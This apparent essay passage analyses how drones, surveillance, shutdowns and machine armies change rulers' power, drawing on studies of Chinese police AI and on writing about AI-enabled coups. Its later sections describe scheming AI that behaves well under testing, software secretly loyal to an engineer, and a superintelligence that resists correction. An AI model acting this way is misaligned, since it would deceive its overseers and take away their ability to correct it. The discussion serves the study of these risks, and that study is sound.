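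Air defence protects a ruler in much the same way, by keeping out aircraft that might help the rebels. It can also protect him from attacks by his own air force, such as the bombing of Ngo Dinh Diem's palace by two of his pilots. It is useless against a crowd. Losing control of the sky doesn't necessarily bring a ruler down. In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one commenter argues that states now often go to war to leave an opponent without air defences or a capable army, with little interest in occupying it. Another replies that bombing can limit what a government does abroad, but that people with rifles still have to defeat it on the ground.

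Fortifications seem the most purely territorial of the seven, but they can also be used against a country's own population. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. The government called the wall an "anti-fascist protection rampart", as though it were for territorial defence, but it took away the easiest way of opposing the regime, which was to leave. The wall also needed thousands of willing guards. On the night of 9 November 1989, the officer in charge of one crossing faced a crowd, had no clear orders, and opened the gate.

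### Drones for rebels and governments

A small drone with an explosive charge costs a few hundred dollars, and its pilot can use the camera to follow one person through a doorway. By Orwell's rule that cheap, simple weapons help ordinary people resist their rulers, such drones should favour rebels, and rebels have used them. In Myanmar, opponents of the generals who seized power in 2021 used commercial drones to drop home-made bombs on army posts. Syrian rebels used small exploding drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

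Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Myanmar's army answered rebel drones with jammers and large numbers of its own drones, and the rebels lost much of their advantage. In Haiti, the government has used explosive drones since March 2025 against the gangs that control most of the capital. One strike that September killed at least eight children. Because almost anyone can buy a drone, the advantage goes to the side that can replace thousands of them and keep the other side's from flying. That side will often be the government, but Assad lost despite having an air force and two foreign allies.

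*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that governments will gain from smart weapons. If factories can produce these weapons in huge numbers, a state's military strength may no longer depend on popular support, and finding and killing dissenters may become fairly cheap. One commenter thinks the outcome depends on which people matter most in war. If wars depend on young engineers who can fly drones at the front, a state has to win the loyalty of a large class of them. If wars depend on the most advanced AI models, the state needs the loyalty of only a few hundred powerful people in technology companies and some thousands of engineers, and can watch and manipulate everyone else.

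The commenters also disagree about whether machines can hold down a hostile population. One argues that no number of robots could secure a mine among people determined to sabotage it, unless the owner was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. That would repeat the mass killing at Hama with more accurate weapons. A drone can hit one person in a crowd, but its pilot has to know which person to hit, and a government that lacks this information may be no better off than one with artillery. The government needs informers or surveillance to get it.

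### Police purchases and protest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the most thorough test of whether face recognition protects a regime. They gathered news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and sorted through almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 face-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from these companies. In one of them, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The paper then compares prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next.

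The police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it. But some other change in the prefecture, such as a factory closing, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

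Beraja and colleagues used weather to test whether unrest caused the police to buy more AI. A thunderstorm can change whether people protest in a particular city on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. The researchers combined 18 weather measures with one another and with a marker for unrest elsewhere that day, then used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The police also bought more AI after unrest that the weather had predicted. The estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, though its size is uncertain. The procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24.

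Whether the purchases reduced later unrest is harder to tell, because the police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause protests. The paper therefore tests whether weather that usually brings people out has less effect on unrest where the police already own more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in the unrest predicted from the weather came with 0.92 more actual unrest. With one standard deviation more police AI, that figure was 0.23 lower, a reduction of about 25%. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about 50%. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

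Better-run cities might buy more AI and also have fewer protests for other reasons. To check this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought. The estimated effect was about a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A history of unrest didn't reduce the effect of the weather either. Both results make it more likely that the police systems were responsible.

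The evidence is good, but prefectures did not receive AI at random, and the main estimate of the reduction in unrest is significant only at the 10 per cent level in its simplest form (5 per cent with all the controls). The record of unrest comes from news reports in a country that censors news, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands, such as requests for aid, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Preventing these isn't the same as preventing the overthrow of the Communist Party, and the paper says that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI. The paper also cannot show whether the systems worked by leading police to organisers or by frightening people into staying at home.

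The paper also provides evidence on how many willing people the ruler needs. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. A desk officer working from a list of matches has less opportunity to look away than a patrolman who recognises his cousin at a demonstration.

These purchases may be increasing the number of rulers who can afford such systems. Firms that won a security contract after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and much of the new software was for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler elsewhere who could never have developed face recognition can buy it ready-made, partly because Chinese police paid for its development.

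### Fewer guns, more arrests

A government with better information could leave most people alone. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examined whether Chinese local governments did so. His theory is that dictators usually can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, because both hide their views. They therefore buy off the dissatisfied with schools, clinics and pensions, so that committed opponents have nobody to protest with. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them, and the government has less need to provide these services.

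Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that Chinese counties received at different times. Its first phase linked population records to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and the other 280 did so later. Security spending then grew 11.6 per cent more in the early counties than elsewhere, or 3.6 per cent more after accounting for each county's spending the year before. Xu argues that the true effect probably lies between the two.

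The second phase added street cameras in about 660 counties. Between 2006 and 2017, the average county detained 0.13 political prisoners a year. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more, nearly doubling the rate. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties that had finished the first phase early. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture together was about 60 per cent larger than the additional spending on security, so counties had not simply moved the money to the police. Surveillance seems to have replaced benefits and led to more repression, though of a selective kind.

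Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The early prefectures were ones that the ministry had praised for excellent work, so their police may have been unusually keen in other ways. Xu also treats smaller harvests of grain and cotton in the camera counties as a sign that officials were spending less on farmers, but the harvests could equally have shrunk because these counties were turning fields into suburbs. Political detentions in counties with and without the cameras had converged by 2017. Xu suggests the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide.

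More arrests can come with less bloodshed, as in Greitens's account of Taiwan. Xu suggests that this also makes rulers less dependent on the army and so less exposed to a coup. He didn't test this, but if he is right, cameras could indirectly help to defend the border. In the earlier illustration, a ruler with a dangerous neighbour preferred a useless army because a competent one would stand aside in an uprising. The chance of an uprising was 0.10 a year. If surveillance cut that chance below 0.05, the competent army would again be the safer choice.

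### What protesters do about the cameras

Both studies cover a period before generative AI was widely used. China was probably the most heavily watched country in the world in November 2022, yet crowds in several of its cities protested against Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Police later traced many of the protesters, partly through their phones, but the government dropped the lockdown policy within weeks. Surveillance had not stopped people from protesting when they were angry enough, and the threat of arrest had not saved the policy, though nobody came close to removing the ruler.

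Governments have since extended these tools to smaller offences. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones to watch for women without headscarves, face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, and a phone app that let approved citizens report unveiled women in cars. Using drones for surveillance may affect far more people than using them as weapons.

Hungary's parliament voted in the same month to let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, whom they could then fine. In June the police banned the Budapest Pride march, and well over 100,000 people came anyway. The police later said they would not penalise those who attended. The size of the crowd protected the marchers because Hungary holds elections, and fining so many voters could have lost the government votes. It no longer protected them by overwhelming the police,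 since the software might have identified a large share of them.

Protesters usually counter surveillance with simple methods. In Hong Kong in 2019 they wore masks, carried umbrellas and pulled down lamp posts that they suspected of holding cameras. The government then banned masks. Many protesters now leave their phones at home. These methods protect individuals during a march but make marches harder to organise, because people with covered faces and no phones struggle to recognise and contact one another.

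Later research by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital monitoring suppresses political participation and can expand without much resistance because it is so unobtrusive. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that the effect of surveillance on everyday obedience fades as people get used to the cameras and revise their estimate of the risk. Both claims can be true, since someone may go back to crossing on a red light after a year without a fine but still think that joining a demonstration is too dangerous.

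### Switching off the internet

An internet shutdown is the crudest tool used against a dispersed population. It cannot identify anyone, but it prevents people from learning how many others plan to march, which affects each person's risk. The digital rights group Access Now, in *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), counted a record of at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. At least one was in force every day that year, and Access Now attributes them to democracies as well as autocracies.

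Many of these shutdowns had little to do with protests. Armed conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). Russia, for example, repeatedly cut off mobile internet in whole regions in 2025, and officials said that this made it harder for Ukrainian drones to navigate. If so, the shutdowns were territorial defence. They also gave officials practice in disconnecting a region at short notice, and the drone threat gave them a justification that few people could check.

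The Internet Society says in *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) that there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals. Recent cases seem to support this. Bangladesh's government cut the country off from the internet for days in July 2024, and a student-led uprising removed it in August. Nepal blocked most large social media platforms in September 2025, which helped bring young people onto the streets, and the prime minister resigned within a week. Kenya's authorities cut connections for about seven hours during tax protests in June 2024 and arrested hundreds of people, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025). The president withdrew the tax bill the next day.

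But governments use shutdowns when they are already in trouble, so these failures don't prove that shutdowns are ineffective. Iran's government imposed a blackout during the protests of January 2026 and survived them. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026), which covers 38 countries, Iran had the year's largest decline in internet freedom and joined China and Myanmar at the bottom. The security forces' willingness to shoot probably mattered more than the blackout, but the blackout made it harder for people to find out what was happening and to tell anyone abroad.

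Iran's methods have also changed, making shutdowns less costly for the ruler. Mahsa Alimardani traces the change in the collection *New Digital Dilemmas* (Feldstein, 2023). In November 2019 the government cut almost all access to the global internet for nearly a week, which the Internet Society estimated cost the country $33 million. Since then it has tried to move people onto a national network that can keep running when foreign sites are unreachable. During the protests that began in September 2022, it cut or slowed mobile connections from 4 p.m. to 1 a.m., when people are free to gather, but not during much of the working day.

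Iranians relied on virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country to get around censorship. The government blocked many of them, along with the Google app store, where most people would have looked for new ones. Protesters in several countries have also used apps that pass messages directly between nearby phones, and some Iranians use smuggled satellite terminals. The terminals are illegal and can reveal their owners' locations, but a foreign company provides the service, and the Iranian government can't order it to switch them off.

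### A ministry's secrets and a dissident's

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, and it works equally well for a general, a dissident or a colonel planning a coup. It is so cheap that none of them gains an advantage from being richer. But a government can encrypt its own files while forbidding its citizens to use encryption, or demanding a key to everything they send. This protects the government's files from foreign spies and lets it read its citizens' messages. In a contest between a ruler and the population, such a law favours only the ruler, even though it may look like a compromise between security and privacy.

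Securing a government's computers can also protect both the country and its ruler. In 2021 a group of Belarusian hackers who opposed President Alexander Lukashenko broke into interior ministry databases and published details of police officers and apparent informers. Better security would have kept out these hackers along with any foreign intelligence service. It would have protected passport records, which benefits every citizen, and the names of informers, which mostly benefits the ruler. Whom the security protects depends on whose secrets are on the server and who would suffer if they got out.

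Dissidents also have fewer alternatives when a phone isn't secure. A minister who distrusts his phone can send a courier or talk in a guarded room, while an activist in exile may have no other way to reach people at home. Hackers published private material about the exiled Iranian activist Masih Alinejad while she and others were trying to unite the opposition. Alimardani writes that some of it apparently came from her brother's phone. He was in a prison run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so the people seeking his messages had access to both him and his phone.

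## What changes when machines replace soldiers and police

Cameras and software can identify people for a ruler to arrest, but somebody still has to make the arrest. Others have to drive the van, guard the prison and, if a crowd comes for the prisoner, decide whether to shoot. The ruler can't be entirely sure beforehand which of these people will obey. Obedient machines would remove much of that doubt. They could also hold a border without many people having to risk their lives.

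### How many people have to agree

Suppose that an order needs *n* people, that each refuses with chance *q*, and that a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently:

Chance that the order goes through = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing (*q* = 0.05), an order that needs 50 people succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and one that needs five succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. A ruler who replaces 45 of the 50 with machines therefore makes the order about ten times as likely to succeed, because fewer people can refuse, even though the remaining five are no more loyal than the original 50.

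The formula overstates the check because it assumes that everyone is indispensable. That is roughly true of a chain of command, in which a general has to pass the order to a colonel and the colonel to a captain, but not of a line of riflemen. A commander who needs 50 riflemen can bring 55, and the order then fails only if at least six refuse. If they decide independently, the order is carried out 94 per cent of the time.

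Soldiers don't decide independently, though. They hear the same rumours, often come from the same towns, and watch one another. Suppose nine orders in ten seem ordinary, and each soldier refuses any one of these with probability 0.01. The tenth order shocks them, perhaps because their neighbours may be in the crowd, and each soldier refuses it with probability 0.41. The average probability of refusal is still 0.05. In the extreme case, the soldiers either all obey or all refuse.

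| Chance that the order goes through | 5 needed, none spare | 50 needed, none spare | 50 needed, 5 spare | 50 needed, 10 spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refusals | 77% | 8% | 94% | over 99% |
| One order in ten shocks everyone | 86% | 54% | 90% | 90% |
| All obey or all refuse | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When soldiers tend to refuse together, a lone objector is less likely to stop an order that needs everyone. But a few spare soldiers no longer solve the ruler's problem, because the spares refuse along with the rest. This happened in February 1917, when Russian regiments joined the crowds, and again when the Romanian army refused to save Ceaușescu. Human forces are thus a weak check on orders that trouble only a few of their members, but a much better one on orders that disgust nearly all of them.

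Soldiers can also obstruct an order without refusing it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said this was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively.

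A fleet of robots running identical software is close to the bottom row of the table, since the whole fleet either carries out an order or does not. But the ruler can find out in advance which it will do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that developers could test artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many simulated situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A general cannot rehearse a massacre with his conscripts to see who objects, but he could run the order through the software a thousand times and have engineers retrain any version that refused.

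### A strong army that does not plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that police forces, intelligence services and armies tie a government to its people in two ways. If the government badly mistreats the forces, or the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individuals. Automation weakens both ties. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people can control AI systems, those systems, unlike some human officials, do not build a following or defy a superior on grounds of conscience.

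An autocrat has a further reason to want such forces, because measures against coups have made many armies worse at fighting. In the model of a ruler's yearly risk, obedient machines lower *k*, the danger from a competent army, without lowering *c*, its competence. Tanks and aircraft without crews can train together every week, since there are no crews to form friendships and share complaints about the president. The ruler can also stop appointing relatives to command divisions.

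If machines let autocrats stay in power without weakening their armies, those armies can more easily conquer neighbouring countries, which therefore need better defences. In 1980, Iran benefited from Saddam Hussein's tight control over his generals, which made Iraq's army less effective.

The neighbours may respond by automating too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments towards AI, because a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. Hamilton described much the same process with standing armies, which spread from one threatened state to the next. A democracy could therefore buy machine forces to defend its territory and discover later that its president no longer needs the consent of soldiers, even if nobody in the country wanted a dictatorship.

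Democracies might also lose an advantage in war. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, reports that they have an impressive battlefield record. Explanations include motivated soldiers, inventive civilian industries and more care in choosing which wars to fight. Machines do not need motivating, and if AI also does the inventing, an autocracy may be able to match a democracy's weapons. Democracies would presumably still choose their wars more carefully. But von Knebel notes that researchers disagree about whether democracy causes the victories, so it is unclear how much of an advantage democracies have to lose.

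He also suggests, with little argument, that AI could make coups less likely by giving autocrats a military advantage. This is plausible for coups by colonels, but whether it holds for coups in general depends on who controls the machines.

### Defending a border without its people

If machines defend the border, a government has much less reason to offer rights in exchange for military service. Von Knebel concludes that extending the vote as compensation for conscription will become obsolete. His review concentrates on democracies that formed with the cooperation of existing elites and leaves out revolutions, so it is more useful for explaining why rulers might stop making concessions than for predicting how people would respond.

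The change is probably some way off for most armies. Von Knebel himself doubts that drones will entirely replace people in the near term. Ukraine and Russia have fought with more drones than any armies before them, yet Ukraine was so short of infantry in April 2024 that it lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25. In the meantime, military bargaining power may pass to fewer people with rarer skills. A government that needs 10,000 technicians has to keep them content, but it can do this with high salaries, which don't help a farmer who would once have been a soldier.

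People would still have some power over a government that needed their taxes, and von Knebel thinks this might continue to protect them to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because if AI systems did most of the work, most tax would come from the profits of whoever owned them. They compare such a government to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Both could be right at different times, since machines may well take over guarding borders before they take over most paid work. People could then still use their taxes to bargain with the government after it stopped needing them to guard its borders.

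People who lose this hold over their ruler would not necessarily become poor. Von Knebel suggests that rulers might keep providing services to secure their position, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that these could be the most stable autocracies because they would be popular. But if the next ruler were less generous, the people would have no way to make that ruler maintain the services.

He considers what might happen if autonomous weapons became widely available to groups outside the state. Governments might again have to appease their populations, but fear of those groups might also drive people towards a protector, the danger that Buterin described.

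### The people who control the machines

Somebody has to train the software for a machine army, approve its updates and guard the codes used to command it. These people could turn the army against the ruler with very few accomplices, which makes them more dangerous than mutinous officers in one important respect.

Plotters face the same arithmetic as a ruler who gives an order. If each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, a plot with 50 members has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot with five has about a 77 per cent chance. Large human armies therefore give a ruler some protection, because a coup usually needs many people and any of them may talk. The ruler loses this protection if five people can redirect a machine army.

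*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could help one person or a small group seize or keep power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, and then ignore an election without anyone's cooperation. An engineer or executive could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Inspections might miss this loyalty, and it might spread to later systems if the compromised ones helped to build them. A small group might also have sole access to AI that could plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computers.

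The precautions needed depend on whom the robots obey. If they obey only the president, his regime is very well defended, and the population needs protection from him. If they secretly obey an engineer, both the president and the population are in danger. Inspecting the software for hidden loyalties would help against the engineer but not against the president, who would control the robots openly.

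The company that builds the most capable system has it before any government does. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, in which a developer uses a system itself without offering it to anyone else. They warn that a company could use such systems to speed up its own research and gather power without outsiders noticing, until it could disrupt democratic institutions. They recommend an oversight board, confidential reports to government and limits on which employees can use the systems. They do not forecast that this will happen, and they acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally.

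*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence, describes a scenario in which the American military research agency DARPA builds a superintelligent system and the programme head refuses an order from Congress to hand it over. If the president sends troops to seize the data centres, the system defeats them. A commenter replies that DARPA officials would probably hand it over voluntarily, noting that J. Robert Oppenheimer did not try to seize power with the atomic bomb. The commenter may be right about DARPA officials, but the bomb is a poor comparison. Oppenheimer could not have used one without aircraft and the cooperation of their crews and much of the American military, whereas the programme head in the essay needs only the system.

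Rulers will presumably try to guard against their engineers as they have guarded against their officers. They could require several officials to approve every update. If each of five officials has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, requiring any three to sign cuts the risk that disloyal officials could approve an update by themselves to about 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if one official could approve it alone. This assumes that the officials' loyalties are independent, which plotters try to prevent. The rule would also delay an urgent repair if an enemy found a way to jam the whole fleet. A ruler could instead buy two robot forces from rival suppliers, but forces that cannot share information may fight together no better than Iran's two armies did.

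A machine guard also gives foreign governments a new way to remove a ruler. Without one, a foreign intelligence service has to recruit an insider, such as a colonel, who might lose his nerve or be working for the secret police. With one, it might need only a flaw in the software or a stolen code. Keeping the system off the internet would help, but is not enough. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, while the plant's operators saw normal readings on their screens.

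States that buy their machines abroad will also depend on the supplier. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, declined a Ukrainian request to activate it around Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. A supplier with similar control over the machines guarding a ruler could threaten to switch them off. To stay safe from his own people, the ruler would have to stay on good terms with a foreign company and the government that regulates it.

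### What it would take to make a regime permanent

A regime can lock in its rule indefinitely only if it is safe from both invaders and its own population. A ruler could still lose office to an invader despite having a perfectly loyal machine guard, or to his own population despite having an unbreakable border.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention and internal rebellion separately among the reasons governments have not lasted. Foreign armies, for example, ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after 12 years. They say rebellions have succeeded either because essential supporters such as soldiers joined in or stood aside, or because the rebels were strong enough to win against united opposition. AI systems that shared the regime's goals would rule out betrayal by its supporters. If the regime was also much more powerful than its population, rebels without inside help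 would have no realistic chance of winning.

To see what each kind of safety is worth, suppose a regime faces a constant 5 per cent chance each year of falling to its own people and a constant 1 per cent chance of falling to outsiders.

| Yearly risk from inside | Yearly risk from outside | Average survival | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 17 years | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0 | 20 years | 0.6% |
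| 0 | 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0 | 0 | No limit from these causes | 100% |

Perfect border defence alone adds about three years to a regime's life, while perfect control of the population adds many more. This fits the historical record, in which rulers fell mostly to insiders. But even a 1 per cent annual risk from outside leaves fewer than one regime in a hundred standing after 500 years.

A world government would remove the outside risk because there would be no outsiders. The philosopher William MacAskill describes another way to remove it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If defence took far fewer resources than conquest, and this never changed, many states could hold their territory forever. He observes that earlier periods of easy defence were temporary, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. Doing so again would require a new weapon.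 If civilisation had already discovered every important technology, no such weapon would appear, and the existing balance between attack and defence would remain.

MacAskill thinks defence could plausibly become permanently dominant when people settle other star systems, if these are easy to hold against attackers. Whoever reached or bought a system first could keep it indefinitely, so the rules for allocating systems would matter enormously. He takes no position on whether permanent defence-dominance would be good overall, but says it could end conquest, which has historically been one source of political change. Governments are a long way from making decisions about star systems, but the same reasoning applies to any land that is permanently easy to defend.

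In that argument, defence-dominance concerns territory, resources and positions of power, and it removes the threat of interference by outsiders. MacAskill deals with rebellion separately, saying that advanced technology will let leaders prevent it unless somebody deliberately limits their ability to do so. Defence-dominance and the power to prevent rebellion could together make a world of tyrannies permanent. But if defence-dominance arrived while populations could still replace their rulers, it might preserve free governments just as securely, so it matters a great deal which comes first.

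Even weapons that made borders permanently safe would not keep out every foreign influence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A regime in a world of many states would also have to control what its people knew about other countries, or ensure that its officials never compared those countries with their own. World government would make lock-in easier because there would be no other countries to compare it with.

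Rulers also die, and their successors may change their policies. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. The number is small because most dictators lose power in some other way first. Once machines prevented coups and invasions, death would become a much more important limit. AI systems could continue to enforce a dead ruler's instructions, with copies in many places so that no accident destroyed them all.

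A regime would not need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their position for ten years and use that time to develop the means of staying for another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The term makes the process sound more certain than it is, since a ruler could make a fatal mistake in any of these periods. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly argues that very long-lasting institutions are possible, not that they are likely. It expresses less confidence that AI systems would keep their intended goals than that an already dominant regime could suppress its rivals.

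### What a president can do without robots

Discussions of robot armies concentrate on reducing *n*, the number of people whose agreement a ruler needs. A ruler can also reduce *q*, the chance that each of them refuses. An official who would never help to storm parliament may be willing to transfer an awkward judge or delay an inconvenient inquiry. If 50 people are essential and an order is ambiguous enough to cut each person's chance of refusal from 0.05 to 0.005, all of them will comply 78 per cent of the time. That is about as often as if the ruler had kept the original order and replaced 45 of them with machines.

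Heads of government already command the security forces, their subordinates normally assume that their orders are lawful, and courts tend to defer to them on national security. A judge who does object may take months to rule, and by then the action may be impossible to undo. A leader can succeed even if opponents disagree with every step, as long as each of them would rather not be the first to resist.

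Constitutional amendments in 2020 allowed Vladimir Putin to remain president until 2036, and he did not need machine soldiers to get them. Parliament approved the amendments and the government held a national vote. Most of what keeps a ruler like this in office is not weaponry. Stronger courts and a legislature that controls the budget may do more to prevent permanent rule than a ban on armed robots.

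Yet a ruler who relies on acquiescence still needs people, and they can withdraw it quickly. Ceaușescu had all the powers of his office and lost them within days once the army stopped firing. Machine forces would matter most at the point when human soldiers would stop firing. If an order depends on five people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of refusing, it goes through about 98 per cent of the time. A president can also use ordinary executive power to bring the machines into service, because warning of a foreign threat gives him a respectable reason to want an automated army under his direct command.

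### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Designers could instead build machines that are more likely than soldiers to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should refuse to break the law, even if breaking it would benefit the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law about human agents, such as employees, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants. Otherwise an employer could profit from crimes by having somebody else commit them.

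Software that reliably followed the law could restrain a security force better than conscience does. If the law forbade firing on a peaceful march, every copy would refuse to fire, and the commander could not get around this by bringing in more machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI follow the law and that no single official control it.

Machines that follow the law can help preserve limited government, but under a dictator they may enforce his decrees more consistently than policemen would. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to pass laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution, and a machine that followed the law perfectly would have enforced them.

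Laws written for people also don't cover some of what machines can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful at superhuman speed or scale. A policeman might remember a few faces from a demonstration, but a machine could remember everyone at every demonstration. Many offences also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that test to software.

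The system would also have to judge quickly whether an order is lawful. A court can spend a year deciding whether an emergency decree was valid, but a drone over a crowd has seconds. Refusing whenever the law is unclear may make the system useless in a war, where commanders often act on incomplete information, but obeying in those cases could let a ruler get what he wants through a series of ambiguous orders.

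A simpler rule might separate territorial defence from regime defence. A state could build armed drones that work only within, say, 50 kilometres of the border, so that they could stop an invading column but not patrol the capital. This limit is harder to impose on an infantry division, which can drive to the capital. However, the drones could not attack invaders who advanced beyond the 50 kilometres, and false satellite signals might mislead them about their location. The rule would also not stop the state from using them against people in cities near the border, and whoever controlled the software updates could extend the limit to cover the capital.

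*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* considers a superintelligence that refuses any order to violate civil liberties. It says that such a system would have to resist later attempts to change it, because otherwise a ruler could remove the protection by retraining it. But the system would then also resist engineers trying to correct a mistake. The essay adds that the people who train the system would hold the real power, so outsiders would have to be able to audit their work before the system became too strong to oppose. One commenter proposes first building a correctable AI and ordering it to design the uncorrectable one. As another commenter replies, people would then have to trust the correctable AI.

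### Machines that do not reliably obey

Engineers cannot yet guarantee that machines will obey orders. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that this problem is unsolved and that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. It suggests that enough time and effort would probably solve the problem, and most of its argument about internal security depends on this.

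Unreliable machines would not necessarily protect the population. A soldier who refuses to shoot usually has a reason, and it tends to favour the people he was told to shoot. A machine that departs from its instructions might ignore an order to fire, but it might also fire without one. Kulveit and colleagues consider a worse possibility, in which governments come to depend on AI systems they cannot really oversee, and neither the ruler nor the citizens have much influence over the state.

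Testing may not expose the problem. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend and behave well while anyone is checking. If a guard's software schemed in this way, the thousand simulated orders would falsely reassure the ruler. Software secretly loyal to an engineer would be hard to detect for the same reason.

Identical machines also fail together. If a ruler has 200 human guards, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, he should expect about two traitors, and the other 198 can probably deal with them. If he has 200 robots running the same software, there might instead be a 1 per cent chance that all 200 are disloyal. The average number of disloyal guards is the same, but no loyal robots would be left to protect him. Using different software in different units would reduce this risk but make the units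 harder to coordinate.

A cautious ruler might keep human officers with the authority to switch the machines off, to protect him from faulty software and foreign hackers. But those officers could also switch the machines off if he ordered them to clear protesters from a square, so he would again depend on his officers' loyalty.

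## Governments that were safe from one threat and not the other

Soviet officers faced a similar order in August 1991, when hardliners in their government sent troops into Moscow and planned to storm a parliament building with a crowd around it. Many held back. The Soviet Union ceased to exist four months later, though no foreign army had any prospect of conquering it.

Its collapse shows that a state can be safe from conquest while its regime is vulnerable to people inside it. Famous cases like this can't show how often governments are safe from one threat but not the other, because people remember them for their surprising outcomes. Measuring that would require a list of every state over some period, including the many that faced neither invasion nor rebellion, and an estimate of how each would have coped with both.

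### The Soviet Union dissolves

In 1989 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and about four million people in uniform. At home, the Communist Party's monopoly on office, the KGB (the security police) and the army protected the party's leaders. The army had already put down reform movements in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, weakened the first of these protections himself. He allowed contested elections to a new national congress in March 1989, and a year later the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power. The 15 Soviet republics then elected their own parliaments, and several of these demanded independence. Gorbachev sometimes used force. Soviet troops killed about 20 demonstrators in Tbilisi in April 1989 and more than 100 people in Baku the following January. But he never ordered the long campaign of repression that might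 have held the Union together.

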